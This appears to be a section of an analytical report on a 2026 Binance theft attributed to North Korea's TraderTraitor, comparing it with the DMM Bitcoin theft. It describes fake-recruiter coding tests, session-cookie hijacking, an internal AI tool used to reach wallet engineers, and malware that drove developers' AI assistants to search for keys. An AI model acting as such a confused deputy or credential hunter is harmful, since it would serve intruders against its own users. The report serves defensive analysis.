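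## Fake recruitment in earlier North Korean thefts

The fake interview is the part of Binance's account that most resembles earlier attacks blamed on North Korea. In fake recruitment, hackers pose as an employer or recruiter and trick a target into running malicious software, often disguised as a coding test. US agencies have warned since 2022 that North Korean hackers use job offers as bait. They say one such offer led to the 2024 theft of about $308 million from the exchange DMM Bitcoin.

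### Why the method works

Companies tell employees not to run programs from strangers, but coding tests are common in software hiring, and an applicant who refuses one probably won't get the job. The applicant often has to download a project with many files and install other software it needs, and few people read all of that code before running it.

The applicant also has a reason to keep quiet, since asking the security team about a suspicious coding test would mean admitting to looking for another job. Binance's Engineer B may have had another reason, because the company doesn't allow employees to have LinkedIn profiles unless their jobs involve dealing with the public. Company executives said the hackers approached him on LinkedIn, according to Roberts (2026), in *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer*. A spokesperson would not say whether he had broken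 the rule.

If the applicant takes the test on a work computer, the hackers get a machine that the company's systems already trust. It may hold saved passwords and be logged in to internal services. A home computer is less useful to them, unless the applicant also works on it.

### From fake trading apps to shared code

FBI, CISA and Treasury's *TraderTraitor* (2022) introduced the name TraderTraitor in April 2022, at first for malicious programs rather than a group. North Korean hackers sent large numbers of messages to employees of cryptocurrency companies, often system administrators or DevOps staff, and offered some of them highly paid jobs to get them to install an app that supposedly tracked or predicted cryptocurrency prices.

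The apps had names such as TokenAIS and Esilet, and professional-looking websites advertised them. Each app the agencies analysed in detail had a function that appeared to check for updates but downloaded more malware, including versions of Manuscrypt, a program that lets hackers control a computer remotely. The hackers then adapted their work to the victim's systems, and sometimes finished within a week of breaking in.

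By 2023 the bait looked more like a developer's ordinary work. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, described these attacks in its *Security alert* (2023). The hackers posed as developers or recruiters on LinkedIn, Slack and Telegram, sometimes using accounts they had taken over from real people. They invited the target to collaborate on a GitHub project that used malicious packages from npm, a public library of reusable code. Once on the target's computer, these packages downloaded and ran a second piece of malware.

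The hackers often published the packages only when they sent an invitation, so other people had little time to notice them. GitHub attributed the campaign to TraderTraitor "with high confidence" and noted that the security company Phylum had independently made similar findings. It also warned that the group targets suppliers of cryptocurrency companies. The DMM Bitcoin theft began the following year with an attack on such a supplier.

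### The DMM Bitcoin theft

DMM Bitcoin relied on Ginco, a wallet software company, to handle its cryptocurrency deposits and withdrawals, according to The Japan Times. The hackers could therefore reach the exchange's coins by deceiving someone who didn't work for the exchange.

In late March 2024, a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system. The hacker sent the employee a link to a Python script on GitHub and called it a pre-employment test. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack as Losses Surge* quotes the FBI as saying that the employee copied the code to a personal GitHub page and "was subsequently compromised".

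Copying code to a web page doesn't run it, so the employee presumably ran it as well. The FBI's account, as the press quotes it, doesn't explain how the script worked. Japan's National Police Agency (NPA), cybersecurity centre (NISC) and Financial Services Agency (FSA) described one possible trick in a warning about TraderTraitor, NPA, NISC and FSA's *北朝鮮を背景とするサイバー攻撃グループ TraderTraitor によるサイバー攻撃について* (2024):

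1. The hacker asks the target to find a fault in a simple program that requests data from several servers.
2. Most of the servers are genuine, but the hacker controls one of them.
3. The part of the program that handles the replies can also run code.
4. The hacker's server replies with malicious code, and the program runs it.

A developer who reads such a program may see only ordinary requests for data, because the malware arrives later. The Japanese authorities said the police had learned the group's methods from their investigation. They gave this trick as an example but did not say that the hackers had used it on the Ginco employee.

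In mid-May the hackers used the employee's session cookies to impersonate the employee and get into Ginco's unencrypted communications system. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser to keep a user logged in. A thief who copies it can often use the account without the password.

In late May, a DMM Bitcoin employee made a genuine request to transfer coins. According to the agencies' statement in The Hacker News' *Bitcoin Heist* (2024), the hackers "likely" used their access to alter the request, and 4,502.9 bitcoin ended up in wallets that TraderTraitor controlled. The agencies did not report that a private key was stolen. If they are right about the altered request, the hackers didn't need to steal one, because the normal withdrawal process would have produced the signature.

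DMM Bitcoin borrowed 55 billion yen, about $367 million, to cover the loss and announced in December that it would close, according to The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*. Japan's financial regulator, the FSA, complained that the exchange's first report on the theft had not clearly stated the facts or analysed the root cause. Ginco published its account on 28 January 2025, eight months after the theft. Ginco explained how the hackers had deceived its developers but said the police investigation limited what it could disclose, according to Trend Micro's *2025年第1四半期の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025), a review of security incidents in Japan. Binance gave its first detailed account five days after its theft.

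### The FBI's warning of September 2024

The FBI published a detailed warning about the method on 3 September 2024, after the DMM Bitcoin theft but before publicly blaming anyone for it. *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) describes teams that study a company's employees on professional networking sites and approach dozens of them. The hackers write fluent or nearly fluent English, use details of the target's career to make an offer convincing, and may spend a long time building trust. Some pose as technology companies with professional websites.

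Binance's account fits at least three of the FBI's eight warning signs: a request to run code on a company computer, a pre-employment test that uses an unfamiliar code repository, and a move to another platform to continue the conversation. It doesn't fit the warning about unexpected offers from prominent companies, because the company in this case was fictitious. The FBI wrote the list to help employees protect themselves, not to help investigators tell one group of hackers from another.

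NPA, NISC and FSA suggested that fake recruiters change platforms because some messaging apps let a sender delete messages from the recipient's records. They advised employees to take screenshots and to be suspicious of anyone who repeatedly refuses a video call. The FBI also recommended checking a contact's identity in a live video call. That might not have helped Engineer B, who met the fictitious company's supposed chief executive online, according to AsiaOne. Nobody has publicly identified the person he met or said whether the face was real or made with AI.

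The FBI's most useful advice was that applicants take coding tests in a virtual machine, on a device with no connection to their employer, and that companies with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency let their computers run only approved programs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that keeps programs apart from the rest of the device. Either measure might have stopped the September infection at Binance.

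### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Later reports show TraderTraitor still deceiving developers, but not always with a job offer. The Bybit theft of February 2025 began with phishing of a developer at an outside wallet service, according to Deloitte Tohmatsu's 2026 study of cybersecurity at cryptocurrency companies, *暗号資産関連業者におけるサイバーセキュリティの課題と対策に関する研究調査*. Phishing takes many forms, so this alone doesn't show that the Bybit theft involved fake recruitment.

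The study counts 17 thefts through outside suppliers between January 2023 and January 2026, with losses of about $1.59 billion, including $1.46 billion from Bybit. An April 2026 policy paper from Japan's regulator, the FSA, *暗号資産交換業等におけるサイバーセキュリティ強化に向けた取組方針*, also notes that recent thefts often involve deceiving people or breaking into contractors, not necessarily stealing keys.

The Binance hackers deceived an engineer and misused a genuine signing process, as they apparently had with DMM Bitcoin. But they targeted the exchange's own employees, whereas in the DMM Bitcoin and Bybit thefts they went through a supplier. The Hacker News reports that TraderTraitor also entered JumpCloud's systems to reach a few of that company's customers. The direct targeting of Binance employees is only weak evidence against the attribution, because the 2022 advisory already described such approaches to exchange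 employees.

### Ginco and Binance, stage by stage

| Stage | DMM Bitcoin, through Ginco (2024) | Binance (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier infection | none reported | tampered download by another engineer in June |
| First contact | false recruiter on LinkedIn, late March | false project director on a job site, September |
| Target | supplier's employee with access to the wallet management system | exchange's own engineer, not on the wallet team |
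| Interviews | none reported | two |
| Bait | Python script, as a pre-employment test | code repository, as an "assignment" |
| Next step | stolen session cookies, mid-May | internal AI tool used to reach two wallet engineers, 20 October |
| Theft | altered a genuine request, late May | started its own transactions, 29 October |
| Loss | $308 million, in bitcoin | about $6.3 billion, in many coins |

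The two cases are most alike in their bait. In both, the hackers offered a job, sent code as a test and used the infected computer to reach a system that moved coins.

The timing is also similar. About two months passed between the first contact and the theft at Ginco, and one to two months at Binance. In both cases, the known accounts describe a gap of several weeks after the infection, then one to two weeks of activity before the theft. But any intruder needs time to learn how an unfamiliar company moves its coins, and two cases are too few to show a pattern.

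The differences mostly show that the Binance attack was harder. The Ginco employee already had access to the wallet system, whereas Engineer B apparently did not, so the hackers had to take over two more computers. They also had to make the signing service approve transactions that nobody at Binance had requested. A group could have learned to do this in two years, particularly one that had robbed Bybit in the meantime. The differences would also fit an attack by another, more skilled group.

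Nothing in the Ginco case resembles the malicious advertisement in June, which also fits poorly with the targeted approaches US agencies have described. If a different group placed the advertisement, the rest of the comparison is unaffected.

The attributions also differ. Japanese police investigated the DMM Bitcoin theft themselves and joined US agencies in attributing it to TraderTraitor. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published a statement by the United States, Japan and South Korea that refers to this finding. No government other than the United States has publicly reported its own investigation into the Binance theft.

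### The reverse scheme

North Koreans also take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Deloitte Tohmatsu, citing Chainalysis, says state-backed hackers place people posing as IT engineers inside exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies to gain privileged access.

In this scheme, a North Korean uses a false identity to get a real job. The company gives the worker a computer and a password, so the worker may not need malware to get in. The worker's salary can also bring North Korea money even if nothing is stolen. In fake recruitment, a real employee of the target company applies for a job that doesn't exist.

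Checking applicants' identity documents can expose a false IT worker, but it would not have protected Binance from the September approach, because Engineer B was a genuine employee. A false recruiter may also leave less evidence, perhaps only an account on a job site, some messages and the malware, whereas a false worker's employer can give investigators the worker's application, payroll records and months of activity logs.

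News reports sometimes confuse fake recruiters with fake IT workers. Roberts calls North Koreans posing as recruiters a widespread problem, but the article he links to is about IT workers. Such cases show that North Korea tries to get into companies through the job market, but not how often it uses fake recruiters. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that any of the three engineers was a fake IT worker.

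### The 57 threats

Binance says it had noticed earlier attempts to target its employees on LinkedIn. It is not clear whether the 57 suspected North Korean threats it reported for 2026 include these attempts, or what counts as one threat. Muncaster describes the threats as attacks, Roberts as hacking attempts and AsiaOne as cyberthreats. Since the FBI says the hackers approach dozens of employees, the 57 could be separate attempts to break in or individual messages from a much smaller number of campaigns.

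Binance's reasons for suspecting North Korea are also unclear. If it found malware or servers that investigators had already linked to the country, the 57 threats are good evidence that North Korean hackers were trying to rob the exchange. But if Binance blamed North Korea because a fake recruiter had contacted an employee, the reasoning is circular, and the 57 threats show only that Binance assumes fake recruiters are North Korean.

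It would be more informative to compare this number with the number of attempts by other hackers. If Binance had also stopped 500 attempts by criminals from elsewhere, 57 would be a small share of the total. The press accounts don't include a figure for other hackers.

### How much the method shows about the culprit

Other hackers also use sham interviews, and anyone who wanted to copy North Korea's version could have followed the FBI's 2024 warning, which describes the research on targets, the tailored offer, the slow building of trust and the coding test. The $308 million stolen from DMM Bitcoin this way would have been reason enough to try it, even for someone with no wish to frame North Korea.

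Fake recruitment can still be evidence of North Korean involvement even if other groups use it too. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often North Korean hackers use the method than others do, and nobody has published a reliable figure. If, for example, half of North Korea's large thefts and a tenth of other groups' begin with a false recruiter, a fake interview is five times as likely in a North Korean theft. North Korea took 44% of the money stolen in 2026 before the Binance theft. With that share as the starting probability that North Korea was responsible, the fake interview raises the probability to about 80%. If copying has become common and a quarter of other groups' thefts begin this way, the interview is only twice as likely in a North Korean theft, and the probability is about 61%.

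Fake recruitment could look more distinctive of North Korea than it is, for two reasons. Investigators who regard a fake recruiter as a sign of North Korea will tend to blame North Korea when they find one, and each such case then strengthens the association. Agencies and researchers have also linked North Korean hackers to fake trading apps, shared code projects, attacks on suppliers and fake IT workers, so commentators could have called the Binance theft typical if the hackers had used any of these methods instead.

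In their statement on DMM Bitcoin, the American and Japanese agencies said TraderTraitor often targets several employees of one company at the same time. This habit is more specific than fake recruitment, so a match would be better evidence, but Binance's account fits it only loosely. The hackers compromised Engineers A and B about three months apart, in different ways, and reached Engineer C from inside the company. The earlier LinkedIn approaches would fit better if the same people made them, but Binance hasn't publicly connected them to the theft.

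Fake recruitment is therefore moderate evidence for the FBI's attribution, though it is better evidence against North Korean hackers in general than against TraderTraitor in particular. The 2022 advisory that introduced the name TraderTraitor attributes the malicious apps to a group that the industry tracks as Lazarus Group, APT38, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima. Companies now use other names for TraderTraitor, such as Jade Sleet, so the boundaries between these groups have shifted.

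### Details that could identify the group

Earlier warnings contain much more specific evidence than the press accounts of Binance's report:

| Type of detail | Published in 2022 and 2023 | Reported for Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | digital fingerprints of files, samples of code, names of 29 malicious packages | a general description |
| Infrastructure | website and server addresses | none |
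| Personas | 21 account names on GitHub and npm | the false job titles |

Malware is usually the most useful of these. The apps in the 2022 advisory shared a function called UpdateCheckSync, and several downloaded Manuscrypt. Finding closely related code on Engineer B's computer would connect the Binance break-in to those attacks much more firmly than the job offer does. Binance has described little of the malware. What it has described resembles the 2023 campaign, in which the malicious code was in packages that a project needed, but many hackers could write malware like that.

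As with the IP addresses in the Bitget case, a server that the September malware shared with TraderTraitor would be strong evidence only if no other group had used it. Several of the 2022 websites used the same registrar, NameCheap, but that is very weak evidence, since anyone can register a domain there.

If hackers reuse a persona, it can connect their attacks. Investigators could check whether the false HR representative's social media account or its pictures had appeared in another approach or belonged to a real person. The FBI says North Korean hackers take pictures from other people's profiles, but many other fraudsters do too, so stolen photos alone would not identify the group.

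Once investigators publish such details, however, other hackers can copy some of them. For example, another hacker could name a function UpdateCheckSync, which has been public since 2022. Details that investigators have kept secret are better evidence because a copycat would not know to include them. The FBI may have compared the Binance malware with unpublished details.

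## What part AI played, and what is reported of North Korea's use of it

Some headlines gave AI a leading role in the theft. The Korea Daily's *AI hacking* (2026) appeared on 1 November, the day after the FBI's alert, and Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) followed a day later. Readers could take any of three claims from headlines like these:

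1. The attackers used AI of their own.
2. They took over an AI tool that belonged to Binance.
3. They automated the laundering.

The first is mostly a guess. Binance has confirmed only the second, on 3 November, after both headlines had appeared. There is good evidence for the third, but automation doesn't have to involve AI.

### The attackers' own AI

Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, wrote that there was no evidence that AI agents (AI systems that do tasks themselves) had directly carried out the attack. But he took the speed of the theft and the spread of the coins to thousands of wallets as signs that North Korean hackers at least use AI to improve their methods.

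The speed of the theft is weak evidence that the attacker used AI. The attacker had access to the wallet engineers' computers for nine days to prepare, then ran a script. An ordinary script can empty five wallets in four minutes. The slow part was presumably learning how Binance's signing service worked. AI could well have helped with that, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Other claims rest on researchers' general views of the group. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to Constantin. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques point to wider use of AI, which may be helping it choose which companies to rob. Both articles came out the day before Binance described the break-in, so neither could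 draw on Binance's report.

Of the events Binance describes, the fake interviews are the most likely to have involved AI. Binance says the supposed HR representative interviewed Engineer B live on video. AI can produce a face, a voice and photos like those on the social media account the interviewer shared. The interviewer could also have been a real person using someone else's account.

Published evidence of attackers' AI use can be much more specific. In *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026), the security company Symantec describes a break-in from September 2026. On the first day, the attackers typed commands by hand, with mistakes, and security software stopped all their malicious programs. The next day, they submitted long, error-free scripts for almost two hours. The scripts had labelled output sections, and some comments read like an AI model's reasoning. Symantec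 says it has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026.

A comparison like that needs the attackers' commands. Binance has not published the script that started the theft or the code from the false coding test, and the self-destruct mechanism may have erased other examples. Even with the code, investigators would be judging by style, and careful programmers also write tidy, commented scripts.

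AI also served as bait in June, when Engineer A was looking for an AI coding tool and got malware from a tampered installer. This may explain the headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026). Vibe coding means letting AI write software from plain-language instructions, with little checking. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that AI-written code let the intruders in, and a tampered installer for any popular program could have delivered the malware.

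### Automated laundering

Elliptic thinks a program was moving the coins, probably without an AI agent. This weakens Roberts' second sign of AI use, the thousands of wallets, because a program that follows fixed rules can create wallets and pass coins between them for weeks.

An AI model would be more useful for decisions that fixed rules handle badly, such as what to do when a service starts refusing the coins. The tracers' published findings don't show a model being used for such decisions. If Michael Barnhart is right that outside launderers take over TraderTraitor's coins, any use of AI at this stage might be the launderers' rather than North Korea's.

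### Binance's internal AI tool

Binance's report of 3 November lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Its notice of 30 October did not mention an AI tool. According to AsiaOne, the attacker used Engineer B's infected computer "plus an internal AI tool" on 20 October to gain control of the two wallet engineers' systems. Engineer B was not on the wallet team, so the tool helped the intruders reach two employees who were.

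The tool's role seems to have ended there. Constantin overstates it in the first sentence of her later article, where she writes that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. Further down, she gives the same sequence of events as AsiaOne, in which the intruders reached the wallets nine days later by other means.

The accounts of Binance's report leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the tool's part:

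- what the tool was for, and whether it only answered questions or could also act
- which company's AI model it used
- which systems it could read or change
- whether it worked with the permissions of the employee using it or with its own
- what the intruders did to it or asked of it
- whether it kept a record of their requests.

The word "compromised" could mean two different things. The intruders may have given the tool instructions from Engineer B's account, as an employee would, and it may have had enough access to carry them out. Or they may have tampered with the tool itself, so that it harmed the computers of other people who used it. In the second case, the tool's AI would hardly matter, because an intruder could do the same with any program that a company's engineers share.

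### How an assistant extends an intruder's reach

Companies limit what each employee's account can do. An engineer can usually change one team's code but can't log in to another team's computers. An AI assistant is more useful when it has more access, so a company may connect it to code, documents, internal messages and the systems that install software.

The danger depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it has only the permissions of the employee using it, an intruder in that employee's account gains little new access, but might find in minutes what would otherwise take days.

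If the assistant has wider permissions than the account the intruder controls, the intruder may gain those too. Suppose an engineer can use five internal systems and the assistant can use 40. Whoever controls the engineer's account can then make requests to all 40 through the assistant, unless something checks each request against what the engineer is allowed to do. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy introduced the name in 1988 for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

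The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) warns that agents can combine credentials and tools to get beyond their direct permissions. (Lateral movement is the security term for moving from one computer to others inside a network.) For example, an agent might be allowed to read a document that contains a password and to log in to the system that the password opens. The people who approved each permission may never have considered the two together.

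Such activity is hard to notice because the requests come from a real employee's account and the actions come from a company-installed tool that routinely accesses many systems. This could help explain why there was apparently no alert at Binance on 20 October, though the intruders may have avoided one in some other way.

The explanation fits Binance's account well, because the intruders needed some way to get from Engineer B's computer to his colleagues'. But it's a guess until Binance says what the tool was allowed to do.

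### What Binance changed

After the theft, Binance rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. Of the changes it made, this is the most relevant to what happened on 20 October, but the company has not said what the tool could access before or can access now. Binance also tightened its controls on employees' devices and, according to Cabral, revoked the affected engineers' credentials and tokens.

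Binance also says it has expanded its "AI-based behavioural anomaly detection", meaning software that learns what normal activity looks like and reports departures from it. It might detect an engineer's account suddenly reaching the wallet team's computers. Unusual activity by an assistant that many people use for many purposes would be harder to detect, because almost anything the assistant does could look normal.

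AsiaOne adds that Binance is investing more in AI-enabled detection and is working on a security research fund and on projects with leading AI companies. It gives no amounts and names none of the companies.

### Ori Segal's argument

Ori Segal is the chief executive of Cybore, which makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, published in The Jerusalem Post on 13 November, he argues that commentators have focused on the wrong AI. He says the new thing about this theft is that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did.

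He describes the other steps as conventional: the tampered Homebrew package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. He says security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but few have asked what hackers can do with the AI that companies themselves use.

Segal is right that none of those five steps requires AI. Hackers used all of them before they had useful AI models, and a fake recruiter with a coding test had already led to the DMM Bitcoin theft in 2024. But his argument shows only that the public account makes sense without the attackers using AI. They may still have used it, for example to write the interviewers' messages, even if they could have managed without it.

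His list also leaves out the misuse of EIP-7702, which let a smart contract keep draining a hot wallet. Ethereum introduced this feature in May 2025, so the Bybit thieves could not have used it in February 2025. Criminals had already used it against individual wallet owners, but Binance had no procedure for it. The misuse of EIP-7702 is at least as good a candidate for the new part of the theft as the AI tool, and it did not require AI either.

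Segal calls the theft the first large incident in which the question of the victim's AI appears in the public record. That depends on what counts as large, because a far less costly attack had tried to use victims' AI more than a year earlier. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software. The malware tried to get AI assistants already installed on developers' computers to look for passwords and keys, as the security company StepSecurity described at the time.

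How new the Binance case is also depends on what the intruders did to the tool. If they gave it instructions and it carried them out, Segal has identified a real change in how companies can be attacked. If they only tampered with a shared program, the method is old. Segal had only the public account, so he can't settle which happened. His practical point holds in either case, since a company that gives an internal tool broad access has to protect it as carefully as the systems it can reach.

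### What AI companies report about North Korean users

Some of the evidence that North Korean hackers use AI comes from AI companies, which can see what customers ask their models. Their reports on the subject include OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (June 2025), Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), and Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025 and February 2026).

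| Report | Who used AI | What the company observed | Link to TraderTraitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2025 | several North Korean groups | research on targets, help with malware, cover letters, questions about jobs and salaries | none specified |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | accounts possibly linked to Kimsuky and Stardust Chollima | debugging code, research on hacking tools and cryptocurrency | uncertain |
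| OpenAI, February 2025 | suspected false IT workers | CVs, false references, answers to interview questions, excuses for avoiding video calls | none reported |
| Microsoft, June 2025 | Jasper Sleet, false IT workers | altered photos on identity documents, voice-changing software | none reported |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | false IT workers | invented careers, coding tests, messages in English, daily work | none reported |
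| Anthropic, August 2025 | hackers behind Contagious Interview | attempts to open accounts, which Anthropic blocked before any use | usually considered separate |
| Google, November 2025 | UNC1069, also known as CryptoCore | research on wallet software, attempts to write code to steal coins, messages in Spanish | another group |
| Google, November 2025 | UNC4899 | writing code, researching software flaws, improving its tools | the same group |
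| Google, February 2026 | UNC2970 | research on defence and security companies, their technical jobs and salaries | another group |

Microsoft's names are easy to confuse. Jasper Sleet refers to false IT workers, while Jade Sleet is Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor.

Only the UNC4899 entry clearly concerns TraderTraitor. It shows that the group was using Google's Gemini model about a year before the Binance theft, which makes it more plausible that the thieves used AI. But the activity doesn't closely match Binance's account. Google thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and the devices that connect company networks to the internet, and Binance describes neither kind of attack.

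OpenAI drew a looser link, writing that some accounts were "potentially" related to an actor that a credible source had connected to Stardust Chollima. That name appears in the 2022 TraderTraitor advisory but may no longer refer to the same hackers.

The closest match for the fake interview is Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign in which false recruiters send developers malicious coding tests. Security companies generally attribute it to a different North Korean group from TraderTraitor, although TraderTraitor uses the same trick. Anthropic believed the hackers behind Contagious Interview wanted its Claude model to improve their malware and write deceptive messages, but they never managed to send a request. UNC2970 also poses as a recruiter, mainly to reach people in the defence industry.

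In February 2026, Google's Mandiant described a case that resembles Engineer B's meeting with the supposed chief executive. An employee of a cryptocurrency company joined a fake video meeting and reported seeing what looked like an AI-generated video of another company's chief executive. Mandiant attributed the attack to UNC1069 but could not recover evidence to confirm that the video was AI-generated. The hackers in that case also used a different trick, faking a sound problem that the victim had to run commands to fix.

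Most of the reported AI help with identities, interviews and language went to false IT workers seeking jobs rather than to false recruiters. Anthropic found that some of these workers seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. This matters for cases like Binance's because a model that can make an unqualified applicant sound convincing can do the same for a false recruiter, so employees can no longer rely on poor English to spot one.

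The reports have limits as evidence. Each company sees only how its own services are used, and none can see what hackers do with openly available models on their own computers. The companies identify North Korean users partly by comparing their behaviour with published accounts of North Korean hackers, so they may miss a group that behaves differently or include criminals who behave similarly. Models have also become much more capable since the reports came out, so the reports are probably a poor guide to what a group could do with AI by October 2026.

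### Does the AI evidence point to North Korea?

Even if the Binance attackers used AI, that would be only weak evidence of who they were, because so many other hackers use it too. Suppose attackers now use AI in 80% of North Korean thefts and 70% of other large thefts. Proof that the Binance attackers used it would then raise the probability that North Korea was responsible from 44% to only about 47%. These percentages are illustrative, but the increase will be similarly small whenever the two rates of AI use are close.

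The takeover of Binance's tool is not distinctive of North Korean groups either. None of the AI companies' reports in the table describes a North Korean group taking over a victim's tool in this way. Intruders from any country who found a tool with useful access would have had reason to try it. The AI evidence therefore helps explain how the theft may have worked, but it adds almost no support for the FBI's attribution.

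Records from AI systems could be much better evidence of who carried out the theft than the use of AI itself. If the intruders typed requests into Binance's tool and the company kept those requests, investigators could see what language the intruders wrote in, when they worked and what they already knew about the wallets. An AI company might hold even better evidence, such as records of an account that was used to help write the false project director's messages and that shared a payment method or an internet address with accounts Google had linked to UNC4899. Published coverage of the FBI's alert and of Binance's report mentions no such records.
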